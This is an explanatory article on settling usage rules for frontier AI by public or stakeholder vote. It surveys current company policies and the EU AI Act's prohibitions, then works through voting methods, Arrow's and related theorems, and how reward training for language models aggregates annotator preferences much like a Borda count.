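# Deciding rules for frontier AI by public and stakeholder vote

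## What is put to a vote, and who votes

Voting on rules for frontier AI means letting the public, or groups with a stake in the technology, decide by ballot what people may do with it. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer a medical question and draft a contract. A model no longer counts as frontier AI when better ones appear.

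One model can do many things, so many of the rules about it concern uses. A use category is a class of uses, such as medical advice or biometric surveillance, that a rule can permit, restrict or ban. Companies and legislators already write such rules, and two current examples show what voters would have to decide.

### What a rule on uses looks like

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses Claude, from people using the chat app to businesses that build Claude into their own products. It opens with outright prohibitions under fifteen headings. Under the surveillance heading, users may not track people's movements or communications without their consent, run facial recognition on them, or ask the model whom the police should arrest.

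Medical advice such as a diagnosis or a dose change falls into one of eleven "high-risk" areas, which also include credit, housing and employment. A qualified person with authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before the patient receives it, and the patient must be told that AI produced it. A general explanation of how an illness works doesn't need this review. The requirement can also depend on the outcome of a task. Where the law allows, an insurer may pay a claim on the model's recommendation without human review, but it may not refuse or reduce a claim without that review.

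The second example is a law. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, lists prohibited practices in its Article 5, and the list covers AI systems of every kind, frontier or not. The 2024 text, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, reproduces online, bans eight practices:

- manipulating people subliminally or by deception into decisions that are likely to cause significant harm;
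- exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to similar effect;
- scoring people on their behaviour or personality, where the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of the internet or CCTV footage;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
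- sorting individuals by biometric data to infer their race, politics, union membership, religion or sexuality;
- identifying people in public places by their biometrics in real time for law enforcement.

The last ban has wide exceptions. Police may use live identification to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a specific threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious cases. They need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency they may start without it and apply within 24 hours.

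The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two more bans, which apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Most of the drafting concerns systems that can produce such material but have some other purpose, such as general image generators. A provider of such a system breaks the rule only if the forbidden output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. Someone who uses a system breaks the rule only by using it to produce such material, so accidental output does not count. The ban on intimate material also excludes cartoonish depictions and edits that change only the background of an existing picture.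 A yes-or-no vote on whether to ban nudification apps would settle almost none of these details.

Rule-writers also set different limits on the same use. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that takes effect on 20 November 2026, closely follow Article 5 and forbid inferring emotions in workplaces and education, while Anthropic forbids it everywhere, with a similar exception for medical and safety reasons. OpenAI prohibits political campaigning and real-money gambling. Anthropic prohibits deceptive campaigning but has no general ban on campaigning or gambling. Anthropic prohibits all sexually explicit content, while OpenAI's prohibitions on sexual material concern violence, minors and missing consent. Most of these differences are disagreements about what people should be free to do. Votes exist to resolve disagreements of this kind, and better testing of the models would not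 settle them.

### Who writes the rules today

Anthropic and OpenAI decide their own usage policies. Anthropic says it will update its policy as the technology and the risks evolve, and it reserves the right to agree different restrictions with government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI likewise grants chosen partners exceptions case by case. OpenAI's changelog lists fourteen revisions between February 2021 and October 2026 and mentions no user vote. Users who think OpenAI has enforced a rule wrongly can appeal, but the policies contain no procedure for users to change the rule itself.

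Voters influence Article 5 indirectly, through the politicians they elect. Only legislation can change it, which requires the agreement of the European Parliament and of the Council, where the member states' governments sit. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must also review the list of banned practices every year. Its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), set two conditions for reopening the list: a practice outside the present bans must undermine EU values or fundamental rights, and other EU law must leave a gap. The Commission consulted the member states, most of which saw no need for a change so early. It also held an open consultation in the summer of 2025, which drew 547 responses. It tested the suggestions against its own conditions rather than counting the responses as votes.

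The Council and the Parliament each added a version of the two new bans during the negotiations; neither ban was in the Commission's proposal of November 2025, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Parliament then passed the whole package as one compromise amendment, according to a note from the Council of the European Union. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, accepts that the harms are real but objects that legislators rushed the bans and bypassed the yearly review.

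### Four choices that define a vote

Anyone who wants voters to take over some of this work must first decide who may vote, which options go on the ballot, how to count the ballots, and whether the result is binding.

The widest electorate is the whole public, as in a national referendum where every adult citizen has one vote. It has the clearest claim to speak for everyone under a law, but it suits a company's policy less well, because the policy applies in many countries at once and no single country's public includes everyone it covers. A mini-public is a much smaller group of citizens whom organisers choose by lot and who study a question together before they decide or advise. Its members have time to learn what a "reasonably foreseeable" output is, but everybody else has to accept a decision from people they did not elect.

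A company can also put the vote to its product's users, whom it can already reach through their accounts. But this excludes people who are affected by the product and don't use it. They may include a job applicant whom an employer screens with a model, or a woman whose photograph a stranger feeds to an image generator. Many of the rules above protect these people.

Stakeholders are the people and bodies that a rule affects or that must carry it out, such as developers, workers, users and governments. A stakeholder vote can include the applicant's trade union or a women's organisation, but somebody has to decide which bodies qualify and how much each vote counts. Nobody made those decisions for the Commission's consultation, which received 547 responses. Of these, 409 came from organisations, including 150 companies, 56 civil society groups and 5 consumer organisations. If each response had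 counted as one vote, companies would have outvoted consumer organisations by thirty to one.

The agenda determines which options voters face and in what order. On emotion recognition, for example, the EU could keep its present rule, which bans the practice at work and in education and allows it elsewhere under strict requirements. It could extend the ban to migration control, as several respondents to the consultation proposed. Or it could ban the practice everywhere outside medicine and safety, as Anthropic does for its own products. If the ballot offers only the present rule and the complete ban, voters who favour the middle option have to guess which of the two will serve them better, and the count will not show their preference. The status quo, meaning the rule in force if no proposal passes, is always an option, even if it isn't printed on the ballot. If no rule mentions a use, the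 status quo is usually that the use is permitted.

A voting method is a procedure that turns a set of ballots into one outcome. The result can depend on small decisions within the procedure, such as how to count blank ballots. In a consultation, the same decision affects the tone of the report. The Commission reports that slightly more than 10 per cent of respondents asked for additional prohibitions, and that it understood everyone who left the question blank to be content with the list. The share among those who answered must have been higher.

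Finally, a vote may be binding, which fixes the rule, or advisory, which leaves the decision to a company, a legislature or, in some proposals, a new public body. Under present law a Europe-wide ballot on Article 5 could only be advisory, because only legislation can amend the article. A company could promise to adopt whatever its users choose. But Anthropic and OpenAI both keep the power to revise their policies, so a company could later abandon the result unless a contract or a law held it to its promise.

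### Majority rule and the majority cycle

Majority rule, the most familiar voting method, picks whichever of two options more than half of the voters prefer. It always gives an answer unless there is a tie. Choices about AI rules seldom involve only two options, so a natural extension is to compare the options in pairs. An option that beats every other option in these majority votes is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied such contests. If one exists, it has a strong claim to be what the majority wants, since no other option on the ballot can win a majority against it.

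There may not be one. Suppose the use category is searching software for security flaws with a frontier model, which helps defenders and attackers alike. Voters consider three rules. Under a ban (B), nobody may use the model this way. Under a licence (L), only people who pass a check may do so, much as Anthropic runs a verification programme for security work. Under open access (O), anyone may. The voters fall into three groups of equal size:

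- The first group fears attacks above all and ranks the options B, L, O.
- The second wants defenders to have the tool. It would like a check on who they are, but would sooner have open access than lose the tool, so it ranks L, O, B.
- The third wants the tool for everyone. It thinks a licence the worst outcome, because that leaves a powerful capability with a chosen few, so it ranks O, B, L.

Each ranking makes sense by itself. The three votes between pairs come out as follows.

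| Vote | First group | Second group | Third group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against L | B | L | B | B wins, two to one |
| L against O | L | L | O | L wins, two to one |
| O against B | B | O | O | O wins, two to one |

A majority prefers the ban to the licence, a majority prefers the licence to open access, and a majority prefers open access to the ban. This is a majority cycle. Every option loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner. Whichever rule the voters adopt, two thirds of them prefer the same alternative to it. If they vote in two rounds, the result depends on the order. If the first round is between the ban and the licence, the ban wins and then loses to open access. If the first round is between the licence and open access, the licence wins and then loses to the ban.

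The cycle disappears if the third group still likes open access best but comes to prefer the licence to the ban. The licence then beats the ban by two to one and still beats open access by the same margin, so it is a Condorcet winner even though it remains the first choice of only one group in three. Only the order of the third group's second and third choices has changed, so a ballot that records only first choices would not show the difference.

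Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is what rule a vote would produce, given what people want and how the organisers settle the four choices. The second is whether a majority of the same voters would replace that rule as soon as they had the chance. The second question matters to providers because a rule that flipped at every vote would waste some of the work they put into complying. For the 2026 bans, the measures that the European Union suggests include cleaning the training data, training models to refuse and filtering their output. Permanence also has a disadvantage, because if Article 5 had been impossible to change, it would still contain only the eight bans of 2024.

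## How voting methods turn the same ballots into different rules

A vote can miss the rule that most people would accept even when no majority cycle exists. Suppose 100 people, in three camps, vote on the same three rules for searching for software security flaws: a ban (B), a licence for vetted users only (now V) and open access (O).

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
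| 40 | B | V | O |
| 35 | O | V | B |
| 25 | V | O | B |

### Counting first choices or whole rankings

Under plurality, the most widely used method, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. The ban wins with 40 votes, against 35 for open access and 25 for vetted access. But the other 60 voters all rank the ban last, so it would lose 60 to 40 against either alternative alone. It wins because its opponents split their votes between the two alternatives. The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda observed in the eighteenth century that plurality can elect an option that loses every pairwise contest, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* recounts.

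Instant runoff, also known as ranked-choice voting, deals with split votes by elimination. Voters rank all the options. If no option has more than half of the first places, the counters eliminate the one with the fewest and pass its ballots to each voter's next choice. Vetted access has only 25 first places, so it is eliminated. Its supporters all prefer open access to the ban, so open access wins by 60 to 40. Vetted access loses even though every voter ranked it first or second, because the counters eliminate it before they look at any second choices. A variant called the Coombs rule eliminates the option with the most last places instead. Here that is the ban, with 60, and vetted access then beats open access by 65 to 35.

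Vetted access also wins a majority against each other option. It beats the ban by 60 to 40 and open access by 65 to 35, so it is the Condorcet winner.

The Borda count gives an option one point for every option placed below it on a ballot. With three options, a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. Vetted access, with 25 first places and 75 second places, gets 125 points, open access gets 95 and the ban gets 80. Adding up an option's votes in all its pairwise contests gives the same total (for vetted access, 60 + 65 = 125). The Borda count therefore measures how well an option does on average against the others, whereas a Condorcet winner only has to beat each of them, even if by a single vote.

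In approval voting, voters tick every option they find acceptable instead of ranking the options, and the option with the most ticks wins. Rankings alone don't determine the ticks, because they don't show which options a voter finds acceptable. The next table keeps the rankings fixed and changes only the cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable options.

| Who ticks a second choice as well | B | V | O | Winner |
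|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 25 | 35 | Ban |
| Only the 25 supporters of vetted access | 40 | 25 | 60 | Open access |
| Only the 40 supporters of the ban | 40 | 65 | 35 | Vetted access |
| Everybody | 40 | 100 | 60 | Vetted access |

All these ballots are honest, since no voter ticks an option while leaving out one they like better, yet any of the three rules can win. Specialists disagree on whether this flexibility is a virtue. In a vote on AI rules, it would make the ballot instructions matter a great deal, because "tick the rules you support" and "tick the rules you could live with" invite people to use different thresholds.

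Even when voters give finer grades, the winner can still depend on the method used to count them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which five voters grade three candidates from 0 to 4. One candidate has the highest average grade, another has the highest median, and the third beats each of the others head-to-head.

### When the Borda count overrules a majority

Majority rule and the Borda count give the same result for the ballots above, but they can differ. Suppose that 55 voters rank B, V, O and 45 rank V, O, B. The ban is now the first choice of more than half the voters, so it beats each alternative by 55 to 45. Under the Borda count, however, vetted access wins with 145 points, against 110 for the ban and 45 for open access.

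The argument for the Borda result is that vetted access is nobody's last choice, while 45 people rank the ban last. A supporter of the majority can reply that the Borda count uses rank as a measure of how strongly people feel. Those 45 people rank open access one place below vetted access and the ban two places below, but their ballots do not show whether they would mind the ban much more than open access, or any more at all.

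Open access has no realistic prospect of adoption, because all 100 voters prefer vetted access to it, but including it on the ballot changes the Borda winner. If the organisers leave it off, the Borda count becomes a simple majority vote and the ban wins by 55 to 45. Someone who controls the agenda could therefore make vetted access win by adding a proposal that everyone ranks below it. Philosophers and voting theorists still disagree about which method's winner should be chosen. Donald Saari and Michael Dummett have defended Borda's, and Mathias Risse and Steven Brams have defended Condorcet's.

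### Paying for extra votes

Quadratic voting lets voters express how strongly they feel, which rankings do not. Voters spend credits, and casting v votes on an option takes v² credits. Suppose 60 people mildly favour a proposal to open the security tool to everyone, and 40 strongly oppose it. A majority vote would pass it by 60 to 40. Under quadratic voting, each supporter might spend 4 credits on 2 votes and each opponent 25 credits on 5 votes, so the proposal would fail by 200 votes to 120.

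Under quadratic voting, v votes cost v² credits, so each vote costs more than the one before. The first costs 1 credit, the next 3, then 5, 7 and 9. A sensible voter stops when the next vote costs more than it is worth to them. Suppose a voter values the outcome at u credits and thinks each vote has a chance p of deciding it. Buying v votes brings an expected gain of p × u × v and costs v², so the voter does best by buying pu/2 votes. If all voters estimate the same p, the number of votes each person buys is proportional to how much they care about the outcome. With a flat price per vote, anyone who found the first vote worth buying would instead keep buying until their credits ran out.

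In economist E. Glen Weyl's version, voters pay in money and the organisers then share the proceeds among the voters. Critics object that because wealth is unequal, a rich person's five votes may reflect less concern than a poor person's two, so it is unclear whether the outcome does more good than a majority decision would. A public that distrusts vote-buying may also not accept the result as legitimate. Organisers can avoid money by giving everyone the same budget of credits, but they then have to put several questions to the vote. With only one question, people would spend all their credits on it whether or not they cared about it.

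Collusion is one of two weaknesses that remain when voters have equal budgets. One person must spend 100 credits to cast ten votes, but two people can cast five each for 50 credits in total. If two voters have 100 credits each, and one cares only about rules on medical advice while the other cares only about rules on surveillance, each will cast 10 votes on their own question when acting alone. If they agree that each will spend 49 credits on each question, both questions receive 14 votes from the pair. This makes both voters better off and everyone outside the deal worse off.

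The other weak point is false identities. If each of the 60 mild supporters opens four accounts and casts one vote from each, each supporter still spends 4 credits, but the group casts 240 votes, enough to beat the opponents' 200. False accounts would corrupt an ordinary ballot too, but quadratic voting makes them especially tempting because splitting a fixed number of credits among several accounts always buys more votes. A company that polled its users this way would have to know that each account belonged to a different person.

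### What May, Arrow, Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved

With so many methods giving different answers, it is natural to ask whether one of them is simply correct. For a choice between two options, the American mathematician Kenneth May gave a clean answer in 1952. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out his four conditions:

- the method gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible combination of votes;
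- swapping ballots between voters makes no difference (anonymity);
- if every voter switches sides, the result switches too (neutrality);
- if some voters move towards an option and nobody else changes, the result does not move against that option, and a tie breaks in its favour (positive responsiveness).

May proved that majority rule is the only method for a yes-or-no question that satisfies all four conditions, so any other method violates at least one. A stakeholder vote that counts a trade union ten times as heavily as a small firm violates anonymity. A requirement that two thirds of voters must agree before a banned use becomes legal violates neutrality, because it favours the ban. Favouring the ban may be reasonable. Criminal courts deliberately favour acquittal, and a voter who thinks mistakes with a dangerous capability are hard to undo may want a similar bias.

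With three or more options the position is worse. Kenneth Arrow, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, asked for a method that turns individual rankings into one collective ranking and meets five conditions:

- it accepts every logically possible combination of rankings (universal domain);
- the collective ranking is complete and contains no cycles or other inconsistencies (ordering);
- if every voter strictly prefers x to y, then x ranks above y (the weak Pareto principle);
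- the collective order of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y (independence of irrelevant alternatives);
- there is no voter whose strict preferences always become the collective ones (non-dictatorship).

He proved in 1951 that no such method exists for two or more voters and more than two options. Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except ordering, as the cycle among a ban, a licence and open access showed. The Borda count always produces an ordering but fails independence. In the 55–45 ballots, it puts vetted access above the ban. If the 55 supporters of the ban change their minds about open access and rank B, O, V, the ban still has 110 points, but open access now has 100 and vetted access falls to 90. The ban now ranks above vetted access, although no voter has changed their view of those two rules.

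How much Arrow's theorem matters depends on which of its conditions one is willing to drop. The political scientist William Riker took it as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible. The economist Amartya Sen concluded instead that rankings contain too little information for good social choices. Arrow's framework excludes ballots on which voters grade options or spend credits. Using such ballots is one way out, if one believes that a grade of 4 means roughly the same to different people. Arrow held that such comparisons have no meaning. Another way out is to drop universal domain. If voters' preferences follow certain patterns, majority voting produces no cycles and satisfies the remaining conditions.

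Arrow's theorem assumes that voters rank the options honestly. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about dishonest rankings. It applies to any method that involves no chance, accepts every combination of rankings, always names exactly one winner, and allows each of at least three options to win under some set of ballots. Under any such method, either some voter is a dictator, whose favourite among the options that can win is chosen however the others vote, or there is at least one situation in which a voter gets a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. The theorem does not need Arrow's independence condition, and it does not show how often such situations arise or whether voters would notice them.

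The 40–35–25 ballots show how voters can gain by misstating their preferences. Under instant runoff, honest voting leads to open access, which the 40 supporters of the ban like least. Suppose eight of them rank vetted access first instead. Open access then has 35 first-place votes, vetted access has 33 and the ban has 32. The ban is eliminated, its 32 ballots pass to vetted access, and vetted access wins by 65 to 35. The eight voters get their second choice instead of their last. Seven would not have been enough, so once seven have switched, the eighth voter's false ballot alone changes which rule wins.

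Such manoeuvres can also backfire. Under the Borda count, vetted access wins if everyone votes honestly. Suppose the 35 supporters of open access try to push down this rival, their strongest, by ranking it last, as O, B, V. Vetted access drops from 125 points to 90, but the ban, which these 35 voters like least, rises to 115, overtakes open access on 95, and wins.

### Breaking a cycle at its weakest link

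The false ballots of those 35 voters also create a majority cycle in the pairwise votes. The ban now beats vetted access by 75 to 25, vetted access beats open access by 65 to 35, and open access beats the ban by 60 to 40. Counters who see only the ballots cannot tell whether the cycle comes from tactics or from real opinions, but they need a procedure for handling it in either case.

Several procedures use the sizes of the majorities. *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles* (Holliday, Mossé and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Split Cycle. The counters calculate the margin of each pairwise win, which is the winner's votes minus the loser's. They find every cycle and discard the win with the smallest margin in each. Any option with no remaining defeats wins. In the example the margins are 50, 30 and 20, so the counters discard open access's win over the ban. Vetted access still loses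 to the ban, and open access still loses to vetted access. The ban wins because it has no remaining defeats.

The procedure always leaves at least one option undefeated. If every option were defeated, tracing back from each loser to an option that defeated it would eventually reach the same option twice. The defeats between those two appearances would form a cycle of surviving wins, which is impossible because the procedure removes the weakest win in every cycle. A Condorcet winner, if one exists, wins because no option beats it.

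However, more than one option may survive. In the earlier cycle of three equal groups, every margin was the same, so all three wins tie for weakest, the counters discard them, and all three rules remain. With four or more options, several can survive even when all the margins differ. Holliday and colleagues give an example in which d beats a by 12, a beats c by 10, b beats c by 8, c beats d by 6, d beats b by 4, and the margin between a and b is less than 4. Discarding the weakest win in each cycle leaves both b and d undefeated.

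Another method, Simple Stable Voting, picks between them. The counters list all pairs from the largest margin down and stop at the first pair "x against y" for which x would win the whole vote if y were not on the ballot. They find the winner of that smaller vote by applying the same method again, and so on down to a single option. Here the first pair is d against a, which fails because b would win without a on the ballot. The next three pairs also fail. The fifth pair, d against b, passes because d would win without b on the ballot, so d wins.

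The full version, Stable Voting, also requires x to be a Split Cycle winner, and people have used it in hundreds of elections on a public website. Researchers had conjectured that this extra requirement never changed the winner as long as no two margins were equal. Holliday and colleagues proved this for up to six options and, with the help of a computer search, found a counterexample with seven. A ballot on one use category would rarely need more than six rules, so its organisers could explain the simpler version to voters and get the same winner, except perhaps when margins tie.

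### A veto in proportion to numbers

All of these cycle-breaking methods elect a Condorcet winner when there is one, so they let 55 voters impose a ban that the other 45 like least. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object to this where the aim is an outcome the whole population can accept. They propose the proportional veto core, a standard from the economist Hervé Moulin's 1981 work.

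Under the proportional veto core, every group of voters has a veto that grows with its size. A group blocks an option if all its members prefer some set of other options to it, and that set's share of all the options on the ballot exceeds one minus the group's share of the voters. For example, a group with 30 per cent of the voters can block an option if its members all prefer the same set of other options to it, and that set makes up more than 70 per cent of the ballot. The core consists of the options that no group blocks, and it always contains at least one.

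With three options, voters who rank one last prefer the other two, which are two thirds of the ballot. They can block their last choice if they make up more than a third of the electorate. In the 40–35–25 ballots, 60 voters block the ban and 40 block open access. Only vetted access remains, because just 40 voters prefer the ban to it and 35 prefer open access to it, and neither group is large enough to block an option when it prefers only one other. In the 55–45 ballots, the 45 block the ban and the 55 block open access, so vetted access again remains, although an absolute majority wanted the ban.

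Organisers can find such an option by letting voters eliminate the others. They give each option an equal weight, with the weights adding up to one. Each of the 100 voters in turn then removes slightly less than a hundredth of the total from their least favourite option that still has weight left. The 45 can remove more than enough to eliminate the ban, and the 55 can remove more than enough to eliminate open access, so only vetted access has a little weight left at the end.

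The protection depends heavily on who writes the ballot. Suppose the drafters offer two versions of the ban, B1 and B2, that differ only in wording, and everyone finds B1 slightly better. The 55 now rank B1, B2, V, O, and the 45 rank V, O, B1, B2. The 45 can no longer block B1, because they prefer only half of the ballot to it and would need more than 55 per cent. The 55 can block vetted access, because they prefer half of the ballot to it and need only 45 per cent. B1 is the only option left, so adding a redundant option returns the decision to the majority.

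Chooi and colleagues accept that the mix of alternatives determines how much each group can veto, and they ask for a mix that voters broadly accept. They focus on AI systems that draft statements for a divided group, such as the Habermas machine, which uses a majoritarian method to choose among its drafts. They imagine 99 interchangeable neutral drafts and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting draft, the majoritarian method selects it, however many neutral drafts there are. Under the proportional veto, any group of more than one per cent of voters could block it. In their experiments, plurality and the majoritarian method sometimes chose statements that sizeable groups would have blocked. The voters were personas simulated by ChatGPT, so the results show that the problem can occur, but not how often it would occur in real electorates.

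### Reward training as a Borda count

AI developers already combine conflicting human judgements in a way that amounts to one of these methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train a language model after its initial training, annotators compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these marks by giving each answer a numerical score. The language model is then trained to produce answers with high scores.

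The usual formula for the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that an annotator prefers answer y to answer z at σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large difference means near certainty. The model suits annotators who share one opinion and sometimes make mistakes. When annotators really disagree, fitting the model settles the disagreement by ranking the answers by Borda score, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

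The result holds under idealised conditions. The developer must know exactly what share of the population prefers each answer in every pair of candidate answers, and must be able to set each answer's score without affecting the others. An answer's Borda score is then the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn candidate answer.

The proof starts from the fact that training adjusts the rewards until no small change improves the predictions. Setting the derivative for one answer's reward, r(y), to zero shows that the answer's predicted average win rate equals its true average win rate, which is its Borda score. The predicted rate is the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all candidates z, which always rises as r(y) rises. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and vice versa.

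In the 55–45 example, suppose the options are three ways of answering someone who asks for help finding a security flaw: refuse (B), help only after checking who is asking (V), or help at once (O). If annotators compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for V, 0 for B and −0.99 for O. These scores predict that 63 per cent of annotators prefer V to B, 82 per cent prefer V to O, and 73 per cent prefer B to O. The actual figures are 45, 100 and 55 per cent. All three predictions are wrong, although the scores correctly predict each option's average share of wins across its two comparisons. The language model would learn to favour the check, even though 55 per cent of annotators prefer refusal.

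Handling the data slightly differently reverses this result. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce the judgements on each pair of answers to a majority verdict. The scores then rank answers by how many pairwise majorities they win, and refusal ranks first with two.

Near-duplicate answers can also change the winner of a Borda count. The candidates in training usually come from a language model, which tends to produce the same few answers in many wordings. Suppose the candidates are one V, one O and nine refusals that differ only trivially, with annotators split evenly between any two refusals. A refusal now wins, though no annotator has changed their mind, because each refusal scores 510 points (eight contests with other refusals at 50 votes each, and two more at 55) and V scores 505 (nine contests at 45 and one at 100).

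One remedy is to weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers is closer to it than to any other candidate. Nine similar refusals then share roughly the weight of one. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proved in 2025 that a suitably weighted version of the training is stable when near-copies are added, provided that preferences change gradually between similar answers. Somebody must still decide how to measure similarity, which brings back the developer's judgement.

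Real reward models also depart from the idealised conditions, because they score all answers with one shared set of parameters and cannot adjust each score freely. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that such a model can violate even the weak Pareto principle, which a Borda count never does. In their construction, two thirds of the voters disagree with the other third about every pair of answers except one pair of near-duplicates, where everyone prefers the same answer. Misranking two such similar answers adds little to the training loss, so the best overall fit comes from fitting the disputed pairs and ranking the near-duplicates the wrong way round. Their proof covers several simple classes of reward model and does not establish how often large commercial ones fail in this way.

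When pooled preferences form a cycle, no set of scores can represent them. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the example of three answers that beat one another in a circle with two thirds of the votes each, the same pattern as the ban, licence and open access. To predict a two-thirds majority, the winning answer's score must exceed the loser's by log 2. The three differences around the circle would then add up to 3 log 2, but they must add up to zero because each score is added once and subtracted once. Dong and colleagues also find that a reward model that distinguishes more finely between answers captures more of what annotators think but exposes more such cycles. On real preference data, the model's total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

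Nash learning from human feedback models the pairwise preferences directly, without the score. It treats them as a game between two versions of the language model, each trained to produce the answer that annotators prefer. Training aims at the equilibrium, a version that no other version beats more than half the time. If one answer is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium always gives that answer. In the 55–45 case, it would refuse every time, whereas ordinary reward training favours the check. If there is a cycle, the equilibrium mixes answers. For the cycle with margins of 50, 30 and 20, it refuses 30 per cent of the time, asks for a check 20 per cent of the time and helps at once 50 per cent of the time. Against this mixture, none of the three answers wins more often than it loses.

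Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Paul Gölz and colleagues that this approach has a better worst case than reward training. The comparison is based on how many times greater the average benefit to annotators could have been if the developer had known how much each person valued each answer, not just which of two they preferred. The worst-case ratio depends on a number η, which is large when annotators reliably pick the answer they value more. For large η, the ratio under reward training is between η and a multiple of η². Nash learning keeps it to about half of η, and no method that sees a single comparison from each annotator can guarantee a lower ratio.

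Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change the equilibrium, but adding near-copies can. Mixing also has a practical limit, because two users who send the same request may get opposite treatment. This hardly matters for a poem, but it is a real problem for a rule on who may search software for security flaws.

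## When majority rule settles on a policy and when it does not

The cycle among a ban, a licence and open access involved only three fixed options. People drafting a real rule can set a limit anywhere on a scale, such as how many uses to permit or how closely to check users, and they often set several limits at once. Majority voting tends to settle on one policy when voters disagree along a single scale, but when they disagree along two or more, there is almost always some change to the current rule that a majority would vote for.

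The core is the set of policies that no winning coalition would vote to replace. A winning coalition is any group large enough to pass a proposal, which under majority rule means more than half the voters. The core may contain one policy, many policies or none.

### One scale, from strict to permissive

Suppose five voters decide how freely people may use a frontier model to search software for security flaws. The scale runs from 0 (nobody may) to 10 (anybody may), and the voters' favourite points are 1, 3, 4, 8 and 10. Their preferences are single-peaked, meaning each voter has one favourite point and, on either side of it, likes options less the further away they are.

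Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, proved in 1948 that the median voter's favourite then beats every alternative. He had in mind a committee that votes on each motion against every other, as Vlek explains in *Duncan Black*. Here the median favourite is 4, with two voters on each side.

A majority prefers 4 to any more permissive policy, such as 6. The median voter and the two stricter voters all have favourites at 4 or below. Moving from any of those favourites towards 6 reaches 4 first, so all three voters prefer 4, and they are a majority of the five. Similarly, the median voter and the two more permissive voters prefer 4 to any stricter policy. The same reasoning works for any odd number of voters. With an even number, there may be two middle voters, and the core is then every policy from one's favourite to the other's.

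The outcome depends only on the middle voter. If the voter at 10 moved to 8, the outcome would still be 4. This also removes a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the organisers ask all five voters for their favourite points and adopt the median. The voter at 8 gains nothing by claiming to want 10, and claiming to want less than 4 would move the outcome further from 8. If the organisers took the average instead, claiming 10 would raise the outcome from 5.2 to 5.6. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply here, because single-peaked preferences exclude many rankings.

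With three options, preferences can be single-peaked only if there is an option that nobody ranks last, because the option in the middle of the line is never anybody's worst. The 40–35–25 ballots met this condition, since every voter ranked vetted access first or second. In the cycle among the ban, the licence and open access, each option was some group's last choice, so no ordering of the three could make the preferences single-peaked. The group that ranked the licence last was using a second scale, judging the rules on who would hold power as well as on how much they allowed.

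According to Aldrich in *Duncan Black*, Black believed his theorem could grow into a general theory of politics, much as Adam Smith's ideas had for markets. A difficulty arises as soon as voters care about two things.

### Two scales and a wandering vote

Let voters now decide both the breadth of permitted uses, x, and the strictness of the checks on users, y, each on a scale from 0 to 10. They belong to three blocs of equal size:

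- The narrow bloc wants few permitted uses and, because little could then go wrong, no checks. Its ideal point is (0,0).
- The open bloc wants many uses and no checks, at (10,0).
- The vetting bloc wants a moderate range of uses with strict checks, at (5,9).

Each bloc prefers whichever policy is closer to its ideal point, measured in a straight line. For example, the distance from (0,0) to (5,3) is √(5² + 3²) = 5.83. Somebody proposes four successive changes, starting from (5,3), and two of the three blocs approve each one.

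| Policy | Distance from narrow bloc | Distance from open bloc | Distance from vetting bloc | Who prefers it to the policy above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5,3) | 5.83 | 5.83 | 6.00 | Starting point |
| (5,0) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 9.00 | Narrow and open |
| (2,4) | 4.47 | 8.94 | 5.83 | Narrow and vetting |
| (9,5) | 10.30 | 5.10 | 5.66 | Open and vetting |
| (0,10) | 10.00 | 14.14 | 5.10 | Narrow and vetting |
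| (4.2,7.6) | 8.68 | 9.56 | 1.61 | All three |

A series of majority votes leads from a moderate policy to (0,10), which combines the narrowest range of uses with the strictest checks. All three blocs would prefer (4.2,7.6) to this result. The narrow bloc voted for three of the four changes, yet the final policy is 10.00 away from its ideal instead of 5.83.

Suppose the vetting bloc chairs the meeting. It can put (4.2,7.6) to a fifth vote, win unanimously and close the meeting with a policy only 1.61 from its ideal. Nobody has voted dishonestly. The other two blocs would prefer to return to (5,3), but somebody would have to propose it.

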